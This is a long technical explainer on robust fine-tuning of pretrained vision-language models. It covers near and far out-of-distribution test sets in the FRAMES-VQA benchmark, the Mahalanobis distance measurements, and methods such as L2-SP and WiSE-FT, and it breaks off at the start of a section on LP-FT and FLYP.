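# Near and far out-of-distribution tests of fine-tuned models, and why gains on one can cost accuracy on the other

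## Fine-tuning, zero-shot use and shifted test sets

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on data for one task. Robust fine-tuning is meant to also keep the model accurate on data from other sources. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) compared robust fine-tuning methods on questions about images. A method called SPD scored highest on test sets close to the fine-tuning data (near sets), while another, FTP, scored highest on distant ones (far sets). However, FTP did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on data from the fine-tuning source. Both methods are called "robust", so practitioners can't choose between them by that label alone.

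### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of a model's training. Developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, using broad data not collected for any single task. Much of the work on robust fine-tuning starts from CLIP, an image-text model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, pretrained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has one part that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and another that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs to make the vectors of matching images and texts more similar in direction and those of mismatched images and texts less similar.

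A model with this training can classify images without any examples from the task, which is called zero-shot use. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in computer vision, has 1,000 classes. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and CLIP predicts the class whose caption vector is closest in direction to the image vector. The share of correct predictions is the model's zero-shot accuracy. CLIP reached 76.2 per cent on ImageNet this way, without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million training images. This figure depends on how the captions are worded. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the machine called a crane, so the word "crane" alone is ambiguous. Radford and colleagues gained almost five percentage points by using fuller captions and averaging over 80 caption templates. Gain over zero-shot, which is the accuracy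 after fine-tuning minus the zero-shot accuracy, therefore depends on how carefully the zero-shot baseline was prepared.

Vanilla fine-tuning takes the pretrained weights, written θ₀, and continues training on labelled examples of the task. Each step changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, a number that measures the model's error on those examples. Most training recipes add a small penalty on the size of the weights, λ‖θ‖², which pulls them towards zero, but nothing in the recipe pulls them back towards θ₀.

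Linear probing is a more cautious alternative to full fine-tuning. The researcher trains only the last layer, which turns the model's internal description of each input (its features) into an answer, and freezes the others so that the features stay the same. Radford and colleagues preferred this method for evaluating CLIP because full fine-tuning can adapt the features to each dataset and so hide weaknesses from pretraining. However, linear probing also prevents the features from improving.

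LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, sits between the two. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each pretrained weight matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, and add to it the product of two small trainable matrices:

W = W₀ + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns.

The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the added product BA can alter the layer's output. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model. A low rank limits the directions of change but not its size, so LoRA alone does not guarantee that a model stays close to its pretrained weights. This matters for the VQA results because Huang and colleagues applied LoRA with rank 8 under every fine-tuning method in their main comparison, and their "vanilla" baseline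 is LoRA with no further restraint.

### Training, validation and test splits

Researchers divide labelled data into training, validation and test splits. They train the model on the training split, then use the validation split to compare runs and choose settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) or the number of passes through the data. They compute the final score on the test split, which should not influence those choices.

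Robustness studies normally take the validation split from the same source as the training split, which makes it in-distribution (ID). They do this because someone who deploys a model seldom has labelled examples of the unexpected data it will receive. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, a Google model that takes an image and text and produces text, on 443,752 questions from the VQAv2 dataset. For each method, they kept the version with the best accuracy on VQAv2's validation questions, and they used nine other datasets only for testing. They also used the same validation questions to compute the ID scores they reported, so those scores are probably slightly too high.

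Selecting settings on ID data is a larger problem. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) measured its effect on CLIP by fine-tuning with two learning rates, one ten times the other. The two models differed by 0.3 points in accuracy on ImageNet, but by as much as 8 on shifted versions of it. A difference of 0.3 points is hard to detect on an ImageNet validation split, and it doesn't indicate how much the models differ on shifted data. The two kinds of accuracy can also change in opposite directions. As the learning rate rose from very small to moderate, ImageNet accuracy rose by 5 points and shifted accuracy fell by 8. Any ranking of methods on shifted data may therefore depend partly on which settings happened to score best on an ID validation split.

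One solution is to hold back some shifted data for validation. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) did this for a related problem, detecting unfamiliar images, using validation images that shared no classes with the unfamiliar images in the test. Earlier researchers had often tuned their detection methods on the test images themselves, which inflates the scores.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

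A dataset can be treated as a sample from a joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. Distribution shift means that this distribution differs between training and test. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses the broadest definition available, counting test data as out-of-distribution (OOD) whenever the two joint distributions are unequal.

The joint distribution can change in two ways. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, a pencil sketch of a lemon looks different from a photograph of one, but the correct label is still "lemon". Under semantic shift, the test set contains new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) uses a strict definition, in which the training and test sets share no labels. Both shifts can occur together, as in sketches of animals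 absent from the training data, so *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes.

The distinction between covariate and semantic shift matters because the model should respond differently to each. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) observes that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test generalisation, where the model should still answer correctly. With semantic shift, the usual aim is detection, and the model should decline to answer because none of the labels it knows is right.

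The two research communities also use "OOD" for different things. Zhang and colleagues reserve it for new classes, so they count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution if the classifier was trained to recognize dogs. In work on fine-tuning, the same photograph would count as OOD, because the term there covers data from any source that differs from the fine-tuning data, whatever the pretraining data contained. Sketches are therefore OOD for a model fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs even if its pretraining data included thousands of sketches. Radford and colleagues caution that a zero-shot model can still benefit from misleading patterns that its pretraining data happens to share with a test set. Wortsman and colleagues avoid the terms ID and OOD altogether because a zero-shot model has not been trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet is hardly "in-distribution" for it.

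In visual question answering, a model that writes its answers freely has no fixed list of classes, so semantic shift mostly means new kinds of question. VQAv2 has questions about colours, activities and the number of things in view. Some of the other datasets that Huang and colleagues compare require the model to read text in the image, or to know something that the image does not show, such as the name of the knot in a tie. Unlike in detection, an unfamiliar kind of question is not in itself a reason for the model to decline, since it earns credit only when its answer matches one that human annotators gave.

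### Visual question answering and its score

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, set out the task of visual question answering in its open-ended form: the system receives an image and a question in ordinary language, and returns an answer in ordinary language. Answers are short, and about nine in ten consist of a single word. People still disagree about them, so Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers to each question from ten different people and gave partial credit by the rule

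score = min(number of annotators who gave the answer / 3, 1).

Suppose that, when asked the colour of a sofa, six annotators wrote "white", two wrote "tan" and two wrote "off-white". A model that answers "white" scores 1, one that answers "tan" scores 2/3, and one that answers "beige" scores 0, even if "beige" is a reasonable answer.

According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the official code averages the score over all ten ways of picking nine of the ten annotators, so that machine scores are comparable with human ones. Two annotators wrote "tan", so eight of those groups include both and give 2/3, while the other two include only one and give 1/3, for an average of 0.60. Before comparing answers, the code also puts them in lower case, turns number words into digits and drops articles.

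Apart from that tidying, the answer has to match exactly. A model that replies with a full sentence gets no credit even if the sentence contains the correct word, so fine-tuning can raise the score partly by teaching the model the expected form of answer. People who saw the images scored 83.3 per cent on the original dataset's photographs, so 100 per cent is not a realistic ceiling.

In the same paper, Agrawal and colleagues trained one system on the questions alone, and it scored 50.4 per cent. Their best system, which also had the images, scored 57.8 per cent. Much of the apparent skill therefore came from regularities in the questions and answers, such as bananas usually being yellow. Guessing from these regularities works on test questions from the same source but may fail on questions from another. The ID score does not distinguish such guesses from answers worked out from the image,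 which is why shifted tests matter for this task in particular.

### The 2021 result and the origin of robust fine-tuning

The field began when Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features on the ImageNet training set, a method called linear probing. This raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4 per cent, but average accuracy fell slightly across seven datasets with images from other sources. Accuracy rose clearly only on ImageNetV2, whose makers had closely followed ImageNet's collection procedure. It fell on four datasets, including one of sketches and one of artistic renditions, and barely changed on the other two.

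Radford and colleagues called the result surprising, since a gain of 9.2 points equalled roughly three years of progress on ImageNet at the time. They took it as a sign that supervised adaptation helps mainly on data close to the data it uses. Consistent with this, they found that CLIP's advantage on shifted data over conventional models of equal ImageNet accuracy was largest in zero-shot use and faded as the classifier received more ImageNet examples per class. They said they could not explain the effect, and they left open whether it would appear when all the weights change and not only the last layer.

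Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of CLIP on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.6 to 86.2 per cent, but average accuracy on five shifted datasets fell from 73.4 to 68.6 per cent. When they trained only a linear classifier, it reached 85.2 per cent on ImageNet and 72.6 per cent on the shifted datasets. Training the whole network was therefore one point more accurate on ImageNet and four points less accurate on the shifted datasets. They asked whether one could fine-tune a zero-shot model without this loss, and proposed WiSE-FT, which averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights and improved both figures. Most later work on robust fine-tuning takes up the same question.

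The tension persists for models of this type. Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) report in *The Geometry of Robustness* that their method GRACE, which was built for robustness, raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 10.8 per cent but left OOD accuracy at 57.0 per cent, just under the zero-shot figure of 57.4. GRACE also trains the model to withstand adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to cause errors. Such training usually lowers accuracy somewhat, so this result is not a clean test of how much OOD accuracy fine-tuning can preserve.

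Fine-tuning can also improve accuracy on shifted data. When Huang and colleagues applied vanilla fine-tuning to PaliGemma, its score on VQAv2 rose from 54.4 to 86.3 and its average over the nine OOD datasets rose from 37.2 to 62.6, with gains on all nine. They suggest that the training objective explains the difference from CLIP. Fine-tuning CLIP as an image classifier usually discards the text half of the model and replaces the loss, whereas PaliGemma keeps its pretraining structure and loss. They did not test this explanation separately, and PaliGemma also started from a much lower zero-shot score than CLIP, which left more room for improvement. On these VQA datasets, the baseline that a robust method has to match on shifted data is therefore vanilla fine-tuning, rather than the zero-shot model as it was with CLIP.

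## What makes a test set near or far

Researchers first used "near" and "far" in OOD detection, where a model should flag unfamiliar inputs instead of answering them. Huang and colleagues applied the terms to visual question answering, where the model has to answer every question. The definition they borrowed does not fit this task well, so the meaning of a higher score on near or far sets depends on how they sorted their datasets.

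### Near and far outliers in detection

To test a detector, researchers train a classifier on one dataset (the inliers) and then mix that dataset's test images with images from another dataset (the outliers). The detector scores each image by how unfamiliar it is. The usual measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen inlier. Guessing therefore yields 50 per cent and perfect separation 100 per cent.

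This figure depends heavily on which outliers the researchers pick. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, called that choice subjective and distinguished near outliers, which are meaningfully similar to the inliers, from far outliers, which are unrelated to them. For example, a system that detects diseases in medical images will often encounter patients with an unusual combination of diseases, which is a near case. A completely broken sensor is a far case and occurs less often.

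Winkens and colleagues also proposed a measure of similarity, the confusion log probability (CLP). It rests on how readily classifiers mistake outliers for inliers even after training on both. The calculation has three steps:

1. Pool the two datasets and train several classifiers to tell all their classes apart. Winkens and colleagues used five.
2. Give the classifiers new outlier images, and average their probabilities for each class k. For an image x, call this average cₖ(x).
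3. Add up cₖ(x) over all the inlier classes, average the sum over all the outlier images, and take the logarithm.

With D for the set of new outlier images and C for the set of inlier classes, the formula is

CLP = log [ (1/|D|) · Σ (x in D) Σ (k in C) cₖ(x) ].

If the classifiers put 7 per cent of their probability on inlier classes on average, the CLP is log 0.07, or about −2.7. The more often the classifiers confuse the two datasets, the closer the CLP is to zero, so outliers are near when it is close to zero and far when it is strongly negative.

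Winkens and colleagues applied the measure to three collections of small images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs of animals, vehicles and other things, sorted into 10 and 100 classes, and they share no classes. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers, the SVHN classes had CLPs between −12.1 and −7.6, which is clearly far. With CIFAR-100 as the inliers, the CIFAR-10 classes had CLPs between −4.5 and −2.6, which is near.

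When the two CIFAR datasets swapped roles, with CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the test set, the range widened to between −7.4 and −0.8, and Winkens and colleagues labelled the pair "near and far". CIFAR-100 includes leopards, which look like the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, but also oak trees, which look like nothing in it. A single test set can therefore contain both near and far examples, and a pair's label can change when the training and test sets are swapped.

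The distinction is useful because detection methods ranked differently on near and far outliers. In the comparison by Winkens and colleagues, a method based on Gram matrices, which record how strongly a network's features occur together, tied for first place on the far pair with an AUROC of 99.5 per cent but came last on the near pair with 67.9 per cent. A simple baseline that uses only the classifier's confidence scored 89.9 per cent on the far pair and 77.1 per cent on the near pair. The Gram method beat the baseline by almost ten points on far outliers and trailed it by about nine on near ones, a difference that an average over all the test sets would have largely hidden.

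*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) explains that near outliers are harder to detect because their classes are close in meaning to those the model knows. For models trained on CIFAR-100, several methods had reached about 99 per cent on images of house numbers, but the best result on CIFAR-10 was about 85 per cent. Fort and colleagues raised this to 96 per cent by fine-tuning a model pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. They also tried the sorting task themselves and estimated human performance at 96 per cent.

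The images in the two datasets had not changed, so CIFAR-10 was as near to CIFAR-100 as before. The difficulty had changed because it depends on the model as well as the data.

### Sorting by the type of shift

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for detection methods, separates near from far test sets by a rule rather than by general similarity. Near sets differ from the training set only by semantic shift, meaning they contain new classes in a similar style. Far sets also have an obvious covariate shift, so the images look different.

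Whether a test set is near or far depends on the data the model was trained on. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a collection of small ImageNet photographs. Yang, Wang and colleagues removed 1,207 TinyImageNet images because they belonged to classes also in CIFAR-10. The far sets are handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), textures and scenes. For a model trained on MNIST, however, FashionMNIST is near because it has a similar plain background, and CIFAR-10 is far.

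The rule is hard to apply when the training set is very varied. Zhang and colleagues found that the 1,000 classes of ImageNet left no clear boundary between near and far meanings, so they grouped test sets by how well existing detectors did on them, with the hard sets as near and the easy ones as far. Near sets are therefore harder for detectors by construction, and their difficulty can't count as a separate finding.

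In the 2022 version of OpenOOD, the far group for ImageNet consisted of textures, MNIST and SVHN. Zhang and colleagues moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, two collections of ordinary photographs, into that group.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept Zhang and colleagues' near and far groups for ImageNet and added two more. The "extreme" group contains MNIST, which was classed as far from ImageNet in 2022, and FashionMNIST. The "synthetic" group contains artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failure. Krumpl and colleagues describe the near and far groups as steps of increasing semantic dissimilarity, although Zhang and colleagues had based them on detectors' results.

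### When the model has to answer

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept an image that has a familiar class but an unfamiliar look. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) argues that it should. In one of the paper's benchmarks, a model learns to identify COVID-19 from chest X-rays from a single source. The model should accept chest X-rays from other hospitals but reject X-rays of bones, which are near outliers, and handwritten digits, which are far outliers.

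Research on robust fine-tuning tests models on the kind of images that this detector should accept. Researchers train a model on X-rays from one hospital, test it on X-rays from another, and count the correct diagnoses. They leave out the bone X-rays and the digits because no diagnosis of COVID-19 would be correct for them. Even a far test set in this research must contain images for which one of the model's possible answers is correct.

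This reverses the order of difficulty. A detector relies on differences between the two datasets, so larger differences make its task easier. The same differences make answering harder, because less of what the model learned in fine-tuning applies. Near sets are therefore the hard case for detection, while far sets are usually the hard case for accuracy. After vanilla fine-tuning, PaliGemma averaged 75.1 per cent on the near sets of Huang and colleagues and 37.8 per cent on their far sets, although some of the near sets are harder than these averages suggest.

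### How FRAMES-VQA sorts its datasets

Huang and colleagues define near data as perceptually similar to the training data but semantically dissimilar, and far data as dissimilar in both respects. They credit the concepts to Winkens and colleagues and to Fort and colleagues, but both of those papers instead describe near outliers as similar in meaning to the inliers. Huang and colleagues' definition is closer to the OpenOOD rule, in which near sets keep the style and change the classes.

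Huang and colleagues sorted the datasets by origin. The six near sets are variants of VQAv2, the dataset they used for fine-tuning. They put three other datasets in the far group because, they say, both the images and the questions came from different sources.

| Dataset | Group | What it changes | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (validation) | ID | Nothing. Its makers paired questions with complementary images to balance the answers | 214,354 |
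| IV-VQA | Near | The image lacks an object that does not matter to the question, so the answer stays the same | 119,907 |
| CV-VQA | Near | The image lacks an object that does matter, so the answer changes | 4,141 |
| VQA-Rephrasings | Near | Each question appears in three new wordings | 162,020 |
| VQA-CP | Near | The usual link between a type of question and its answers no longer holds | 219,928 |
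| VQA-CE | Near | Only questions on which a shortcut learned from images and questions would fail | 63,298 |
| AdVQA | Near | People wrote questions that a model then answered wrongly | 10,000 |
| TextVQA | Far | The model has to read text in the image | 5,000 |
| VizWiz | Far | Users' own photographs, which may be poor, ambiguous or irrelevant to the question | 3,173 |
| OK-VQA | Far | The answer requires knowledge that the image does not contain | 5,046 |

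VQA-Rephrasings doesn't fit the borrowed definition, under which a near set should look similar and differ in meaning. It changes the wording of a question but keeps the meaning and the correct answer. For instance, "What colour is the sofa?" might become "The sofa is which colour?" IV-VQA doesn't fit either, because it alters the image without changing the answer.

OK-VQA has the reverse problem. Its questions require a new kind of knowledge, but its images, on the measurements below, are about as close to the fine-tuning images as VQAv2's own validation images. This is close to what "perceptually similar but semantically dissimilar" should mean, so the definition would make OK-VQA a near set, although Huang and colleagues count it as far.

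VQA-CE is really a difficult part of the ID data. Its makers selected it from the validation split of VQAv2, so each question comes from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and only the selection makes the set as a whole different. Huang and colleagues also selected their models on that split, so the questions in VQA-CE had a small influence on the choice.

A test set is near if someone made it by editing, rewording, selecting from or otherwise building on VQAv2, and far if someone collected it separately for another purpose.

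### Mahalanobis distance

Huang and colleagues also measured how far each test set lies from the fine-tuning data. They turned every example into an embedding, a vector taken from inside a model, and calculated its Mahalanobis distance from the embeddings of the VQAv2 training split. This distance takes into account how widely the training data spreads in each direction. For a test embedding z, it is

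S(z) = √[ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ],

where μ is the mean of the training embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction and how those variations go together.

Take embeddings with only two numbers, a mean of (0, 0), variances of 4 and 1, and no covariance. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the mean on an ordinary ruler. Their Mahalanobis distances are

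- for (2, 0): √(2²/4 + 0²/1) = 1
- for (0, 2): √(0²/4 + 2²/1) = 2.

The training data varies more in the first direction, so a step of two units is less unusual there.

The score of a test set is the average distance of its examples. This is above zero even for ID data, because individual examples are scattered around the mean. The average squared distance of the training examples equals the number of dimensions, which is two in this example and far more in a real model. A test set's score is therefore informative only when compared with the ID set's score.

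Averaging also loses information. In detection, Fort and colleagues computed a separate mean for each class and measured the distance to the closest one. Open-ended questions have no fixed classes, so Huang and colleagues used a single mean for the whole training split. A test set whose examples are all close to that mean will score lower than the ID set, even if it represents only a narrow part of the training data. Two sets that lie in opposite directions from the mean can also have the same score.

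### The measured distances

Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025) published a full table of these scores in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, which introduces a fine-tuning method called DiGraP and uses the same ten kinds of test data. They took the embeddings from PaliGemma after vanilla fine-tuning on VQAv2. For the vision score, they hid the question from the model and averaged the last layer's output over the image. For the question score, they hid the image and averaged over the question. For the joint score, they gave the model both and averaged the two parts.

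| Dataset | Group | Vision | Question | Joint | Vanilla accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | ID | 27.84 | 38.70 | 34.81 | 86.3 |
| IV-VQA | Near | 27.17 | 37.08 | 32.91 | 94.4 |
| CV-VQA | Near | 28.67 | 28.70 | 29.55 | 69.4 |
| VQA-Rephrasings | Near | 27.94 | 40.84 | 35.26 | 78.9 |
| VQA-CP | Near | 27.92 | 38.84 | 34.81 | 86.2 |
| VQA-CE | Near | 27.91 | 40.19 | 37.10 | 71.7 |
| AdVQA | Near | 27.66 | 40.68 | 34.97 | 49.8 |
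| TextVQA | Far | 28.93 | 47.10 | 45.72 | 42.1 |
| VizWiz | Far | 32.92 | 46.25 | 45.69 | 22.9 |
| OK-VQA | Far | 27.98 | 48.20 | 40.91 | 48.3 |

The joint scores support the division into two groups. All three far sets score above 40, and no near set scores above 37.1. However, the joint score mostly doesn't distinguish the near sets from ID data. The near sets average 34.10, slightly below the 34.81 of the ID set, VQAv2's validation split.

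Near and far sets differ mainly in their questions. The average question score rises from 37.7 for near sets to 47.2 for far sets, while the average vision score rises only from 27.9 to 29.9. Much of the rise in vision score comes from VizWiz, whose score of 32.92 is well above all the others.

OK-VQA is the clearest case, with the highest question score of all but a vision score only 0.14 above VQAv2's. By this measure, its images are closer to the training images than those of CV-VQA, a near set made of edited VQAv2 images. Far sets may take their images from different sources, but for OK-VQA that difference does not correspond to a measurable distance.

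Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in individual examples. They set a threshold for each score and looked at the examples whose joint score was above its threshold. Of these, 45.8 per cent had an unusual question with an ordinary image, 9.7 per cent had an unusual image with an ordinary question, and 14.8 per cent were unusual in both. The remaining 30 per cent or so were unusual only in combination. The unusual questions included what feed a breed of horse needs and what brand of watch is visible. The far examples in this benchmark are therefore far mostly because of their questions, so results on it are weak evidence of how a model will handle new kinds of image.

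The question score also reflects differences unrelated to meaning. VQA-Rephrasings has the highest question score of the six near sets, although it keeps the meaning of every question. The scores don't reflect changes in the answers, because they are computed only from images and questions. VQA-CP, which changes the pattern of answers, has the same joint score as VQAv2.

Accuracy on VQA-CP is also almost the same, at 86.2 per cent compared with 86.3. This is probably because the answers in VQA-CP's test split go against a pattern in its own training split, which Huang and colleagues did not use for fine-tuning. A model trained on VQAv2 would not have learned that pattern. If so, VQA-CP hardly tests an answer shift in this benchmark.

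### Distance and accuracy across the ten sets

Huang and colleagues conclude that larger shifts in images and questions degrade performance. Under vanilla fine-tuning, the correlation between distance and accuracy is −0.74 for the vision score, −0.63 for the question score and −0.78 for the joint score. (A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy falls in a straight line as distance grows, and 0 would mean no linear relation.)

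These correlations come from only ten datasets, and the one for the joint score depends mainly on the gap between the far sets and the rest. Among VQAv2 and its six variants, the correlation between joint score and accuracy is −0.05. Without CV-VQA, whose score is unusually low, it is −0.47, but from only six points. One can tell from the distances that a set belongs to the far group and that accuracy on it will probably be low, but they are a poor guide to which near set will be harder.

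The vision and question correlations also depend on single datasets. Leaving out VizWiz weakens the vision correlation from −0.74 to −0.56, while leaving out CV-VQA strengthens the question correlation from −0.63 to −0.86. Huang, Tian and colleagues report vision and joint correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 in their text, but the scores and accuracies in their table give 0.74 and 0.78. These figures are positive because they use the negative of the distance.

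Another problem is that the distances depend on the fine-tuning method, because the embeddings come from the model under test. Across the methods Huang and colleagues compared, the correlation between the vision score and accuracy ranged from −0.52 for SPD to −0.86 for FTP. The joint score's correlation with accuracy varied less, from −0.75 to −0.81.

Fine-tuning also changes what the joint score measures. In the pretrained PaliGemma, an example's joint distance correlated about equally with its vision distance (0.32) and its question distance (0.34). After vanilla fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.48, so the joint score depended more on the question than before.

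Huang and colleagues also measured distances with embeddings from ViT, a model trained only on images, and BERT, a model trained only on text, instead of PaliGemma's. These distances varied less between near and far sets than PaliGemma's question and joint distances did. Part of the apparent gap between the groups may therefore come from how PaliGemma represents questions. Some of the images that scored as most unusual showed common objects, which Huang and colleagues took as a weakness in the fine-tuned model's image embeddings.

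As a check, they repeated the measurement with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Where the Mahalanobis score averages the distances of single examples from a mean, MMD compares two samples as a whole. It uses a kernel k, a function that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average k within sample 1 + average k within sample 2 − 2 × average k between the samples.

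If the two samples come from the same distribution, the three averages should nearly cancel. Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 examples from each dataset and multiplied the results by 10,000. For joint embeddings after vanilla fine-tuning, the ID set scored 20.10, IV-VQA and VQA-Rephrasings both scored 20.12, VQA-CE 20.20, TextVQA 22.44 and VizWiz 23.02. They see the same trend here as in the Mahalanobis scores and take it as support for the Mahalanobis results.

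The check gives only limited support. It leaves out CV-VQA, VQA-CP, AdVQA and OK-VQA, which include the sets whose Mahalanobis scores are hardest to interpret. Its values also look like a side effect of the settings. If the kernel is so narrow that each example resembles only itself, the average similarity is 1/1,000 within a sample of 1,000 and zero between samples. The formula then gives 0.002 for any two datasets, or 20 after multiplying by 10,000. The ID and near sets all lie within 0.3 of 20. The check separates TextVQA and VizWiz from the rest, but it gives almost no information about the order of the near sets.

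### Distance is not difficulty

AdVQA is the clearest example of a near set that is hard. Its joint score of 34.97 is almost the same as the ID set's 34.81, yet accuracy is 49.8 per cent on AdVQA and 86.3 per cent on the ID set. Accuracy is similarly low, at 48.3 per cent, on OK-VQA, a far set with a joint score of 40.91.

This is because people kept questions for the dataset when a model had answered them wrongly, whatever the subject. Such questions can use common words about common objects and still be difficult, for instance because the obvious answer is wrong. There is no reason to expect an average of embeddings to reflect that difficulty.

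CV-VQA has the lowest joint score, 29.55, so it appears to be nearer to the training data than VQAv2's own validation questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the dataset is small or has problems. Size is an unlikely reason, since a small sample makes an average less precise but does not lower it, and VizWiz is even smaller.

A better explanation may be that CV-VQA is narrow. Huang, Tian and colleagues describe its images as having one instance of an object removed, which suits counting questions. If most of its questions are about counting, their embeddings could lie close together near the middle of the training data. This would fit its question score, which is ten points below that of VQAv2, while its vision score is slightly above. Nobody has tested this explanation. Although CV-VQA has the lowest distance of all, accuracy on it is 17 points lower than on VQAv2.

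The mismatch also occurs on IV-VQA, a shifted set on which the model is more accurate (94.4 per cent) than on ID data. It occurs within the far group too, where TextVQA and VizWiz have nearly the same joint score (45.72 and 45.69) but accuracies of 42.1 and 22.9 per cent. Their vision scores differ by four points, which may account for some of the gap. Poor photographs can also make a question impossible for any model to answer, whatever it learned in fine-tuning.

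Group averages don't show these differences. The near average of 75.1 per cent includes both IV-VQA, at 94.4 per cent, and AdVQA, at 49.8 per cent. It weights its six test sets equally, although VQA-CP has more than 50 times as many questions as CV-VQA. If a method improved accuracy only on AdVQA, the near average would rise by a sixth of that gain, which would look like better performance under small shifts.

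### The same sets with another training set

Whether a test set is near or far also depends on the training data. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned PaliGemma on GQA, another visual question answering dataset that emphasizes reasoning about real scenes. The near set was then GQA-OOD, which changes the distribution of answers in GQA, and VQAv2 and all its variants became far sets.

VQA-Rephrasings, for instance, is near for a model fine-tuned on VQAv2 and far for one fine-tuned on GQA. This is consistent with sorting test sets by origin, but it means that the "far" sets in the two experiments differ from their training data by different amounts. A VQAv2 question about the colour of a cat is probably much closer to GQA than a VizWiz photograph is to VQAv2. Huang and colleagues did not publish distances from GQA that would settle this.

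A higher score on the far sets of FRAMES-VQA therefore means that a model fine-tuned on VQAv2 did better on three separately collected datasets, all with unfamiliar questions but only one with clearly unfamiliar images. It does not show that the model is better at hard questions in general, which AdVQA tests more directly, or that the same method would do well on far sets in image classification, where the shift is in the images.

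## How robust fine-tuning limits change to a pretrained model

Most robust fine-tuning methods rest on the assumption that a model keeps more of its accuracy on unfamiliar data if its weights stay close to their pretrained values. They aim to keep the deviation d = θ − θ₀ small, where θ is the fine-tuned weights and θ₀ is the pretrained weights. Most of them measure d separately for each layer. Many in effect multiply d by a number between 0 and 1, either once after training or repeatedly during it, using one number for all layers or a different one for each.

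Some methods also use the gradient g, the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest. An ordinary training step moves the weights in the opposite direction.

### L2-SP: a penalty on deviation

L2-SP, which Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed in 2018, adds a penalty to the task loss:

loss = task loss + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖².

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. L2-SP pulls the weights towards their pretrained values, θ₀, and λ sets how strongly. Weight decay, the usual penalty on the size of the weights, has the same form with zero in place of θ₀.

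Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, carry out this pull as a correction after each training step. If the usual step leads to weights θ̃, the corrected weights are

θ = θ̃ − λη(θ̃ − θ₀),

where η is the learning rate. With λη at 0.1, a deviation of (3, 4) shrinks to (2.7, 3.6). With λη at 1, the layer returns to its pretrained weights.

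The pull adds up over thousands of steps, so a suitable λ depends on the learning rate and the length of training. Tian, Huang and Kira tried values from 0.0000001 to 0.1. They object to L2-SP mainly because it applies the same λ to every layer at every step. A large λ holds back even the layers that need to change, so the model fits the training data poorly, while a small λ hardly restrains any layer.

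### WiSE-FT: averaging after training

Wortsman and colleagues leave training alone and change the weights afterwards. With θ₁ for the fine-tuned weights, WiSE-FT uses

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

Weight interpolation multiplies every layer's deviation from the pretrained weights by α, so α = 0 gives the zero-shot model and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. "Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" recommends α = 0.5 when nothing known about the task suggests a better value. Trying another α requires no new training.

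Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually gives a model no better than random guessing, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights. But Wortsman and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy stays high all along the straight line between its zero-shot and fine-tuned weights.

WiSE-FT therefore needs a pretrained model that can already do the task, since otherwise one of the two models it averages is useless. It also needs the averaged weights to produce an accurate model, and this can fail even for CLIP. *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning* (Tian, Dai and colleagues, 2023) reports that averaging sharply reduced the accuracy of a CLIP model with a different image network, ResNet-50.

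Wortsman and colleagues also compared WiSE-FT with an L2-SP-type penalty on CLIP. No value of λ gave a better combination of ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift than the best WiSE-FT weight averages. For that model, letting the weights move freely and pulling them back at the end worked better than restraining them throughout fine-tuning.

### LP-FT and FLYP: a different start or a different loss

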